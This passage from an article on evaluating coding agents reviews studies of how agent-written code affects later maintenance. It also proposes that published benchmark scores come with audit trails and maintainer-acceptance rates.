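1. They removed the bodies of the functions that each task involved.
2. They had an agent rewrite the missing code, and kept its version only if the project's existing tests passed and the original issue was still unsolved.
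3. They had the same model attempt the original issue twice, starting once from the agent's version and once from the human version.

The models usually did worse when they started from agent-written code than from human-written code. On SWE-bench Verified, the four models' solve rates were 1.0 to 6.1 percentage points lower, and the largest drop on any benchmark was 13.1 points. In four of the 16 comparisons, the models did as well or better with agent-written code. When only one version led to a solution, it was the human-written version 64% of the time.

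This is fairly good evidence that agents' code can make later work harder, even for agents. But the models may have seen the human version in training, which would make it easier to work with for reasons unrelated to quality. The tests for the follow-on issue also came from developers working on the human version. Standard complexity measures mostly didn't explain the difference, and small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors were better predictors. These changes are closer to hidden bugs than to the stylistic faults that people dismiss as pedantry.

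Untidy code seems to matter less. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made cleaner and messier versions of six codebases, keeping their behavior the same, and ran Claude Code 660 times on 33 tasks. The agent's success rate didn't change. In the cleaner code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding untidy code, so they had no obvious reason to play down the effect.

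Evidence from real projects is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests for up to 30 days. In the period when agents and humans could be compared, 3.7% of agents' merges needed a later fix, compared with 2.3% of humans'. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges. But the agent that wrote the original code also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work. These pull requests date from the first half of 2025, and a month is too short for poor design to cause most of its problems.

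On this evidence, a redundant comment or an unusual structure is a weaker reason to reject a patch when agents, rather than people, maintain the project. Missing error handling, or a fix that covers only the reported case, is still a good reason. METR's rejection figure combines both kinds of fault, so the share of patches worth rejecting could fall, but not to zero, as agents take over maintenance.

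### What to publish with a score

Ganhotra's article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would also report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require;
- what the benchmark's creators did to limit leaks of the answers into training data;
- how much uncertainty remains;
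- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra wants the same for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE without disclosing what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. An audit trail would also help with private benchmarks like FrontierCode, because a company can publish error rates and the results of outside checks without revealing the tasks.

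These disclosures would address most of the faults that OpenAI's audits found and would take little work compared with building a benchmark. They wouldn't close the gap METR measured, because a test can be fair, well documented and absent from training data and still pass a patch that duplicates a function the project already has.

Anyone who presents a coding score as a measure of useful work should also report the share of passing patches that maintainers would accept, and the share of human patches the same maintainers accept under the same conditions. Readers also need to know the harness, the instructions, the number of attempts, the cost, and whether the agent received any feedback. The time a person needs to finish a rejected patch would be especially useful.

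A company choosing an agent can collect some of this information itself. It could take 50 issues that its developers fixed after the model's training ended and have the agent attempt them without access to the fixes. Reviewers could then judge a mix of the agent's and developers' patches without knowing who wrote which. With 50 agent patches, the acceptance rate would have a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points either way. That is too wide to separate two similar models, but narrow enough to show whether an agent advertised at 80% is closer to 80% or 40% on the company's own code.
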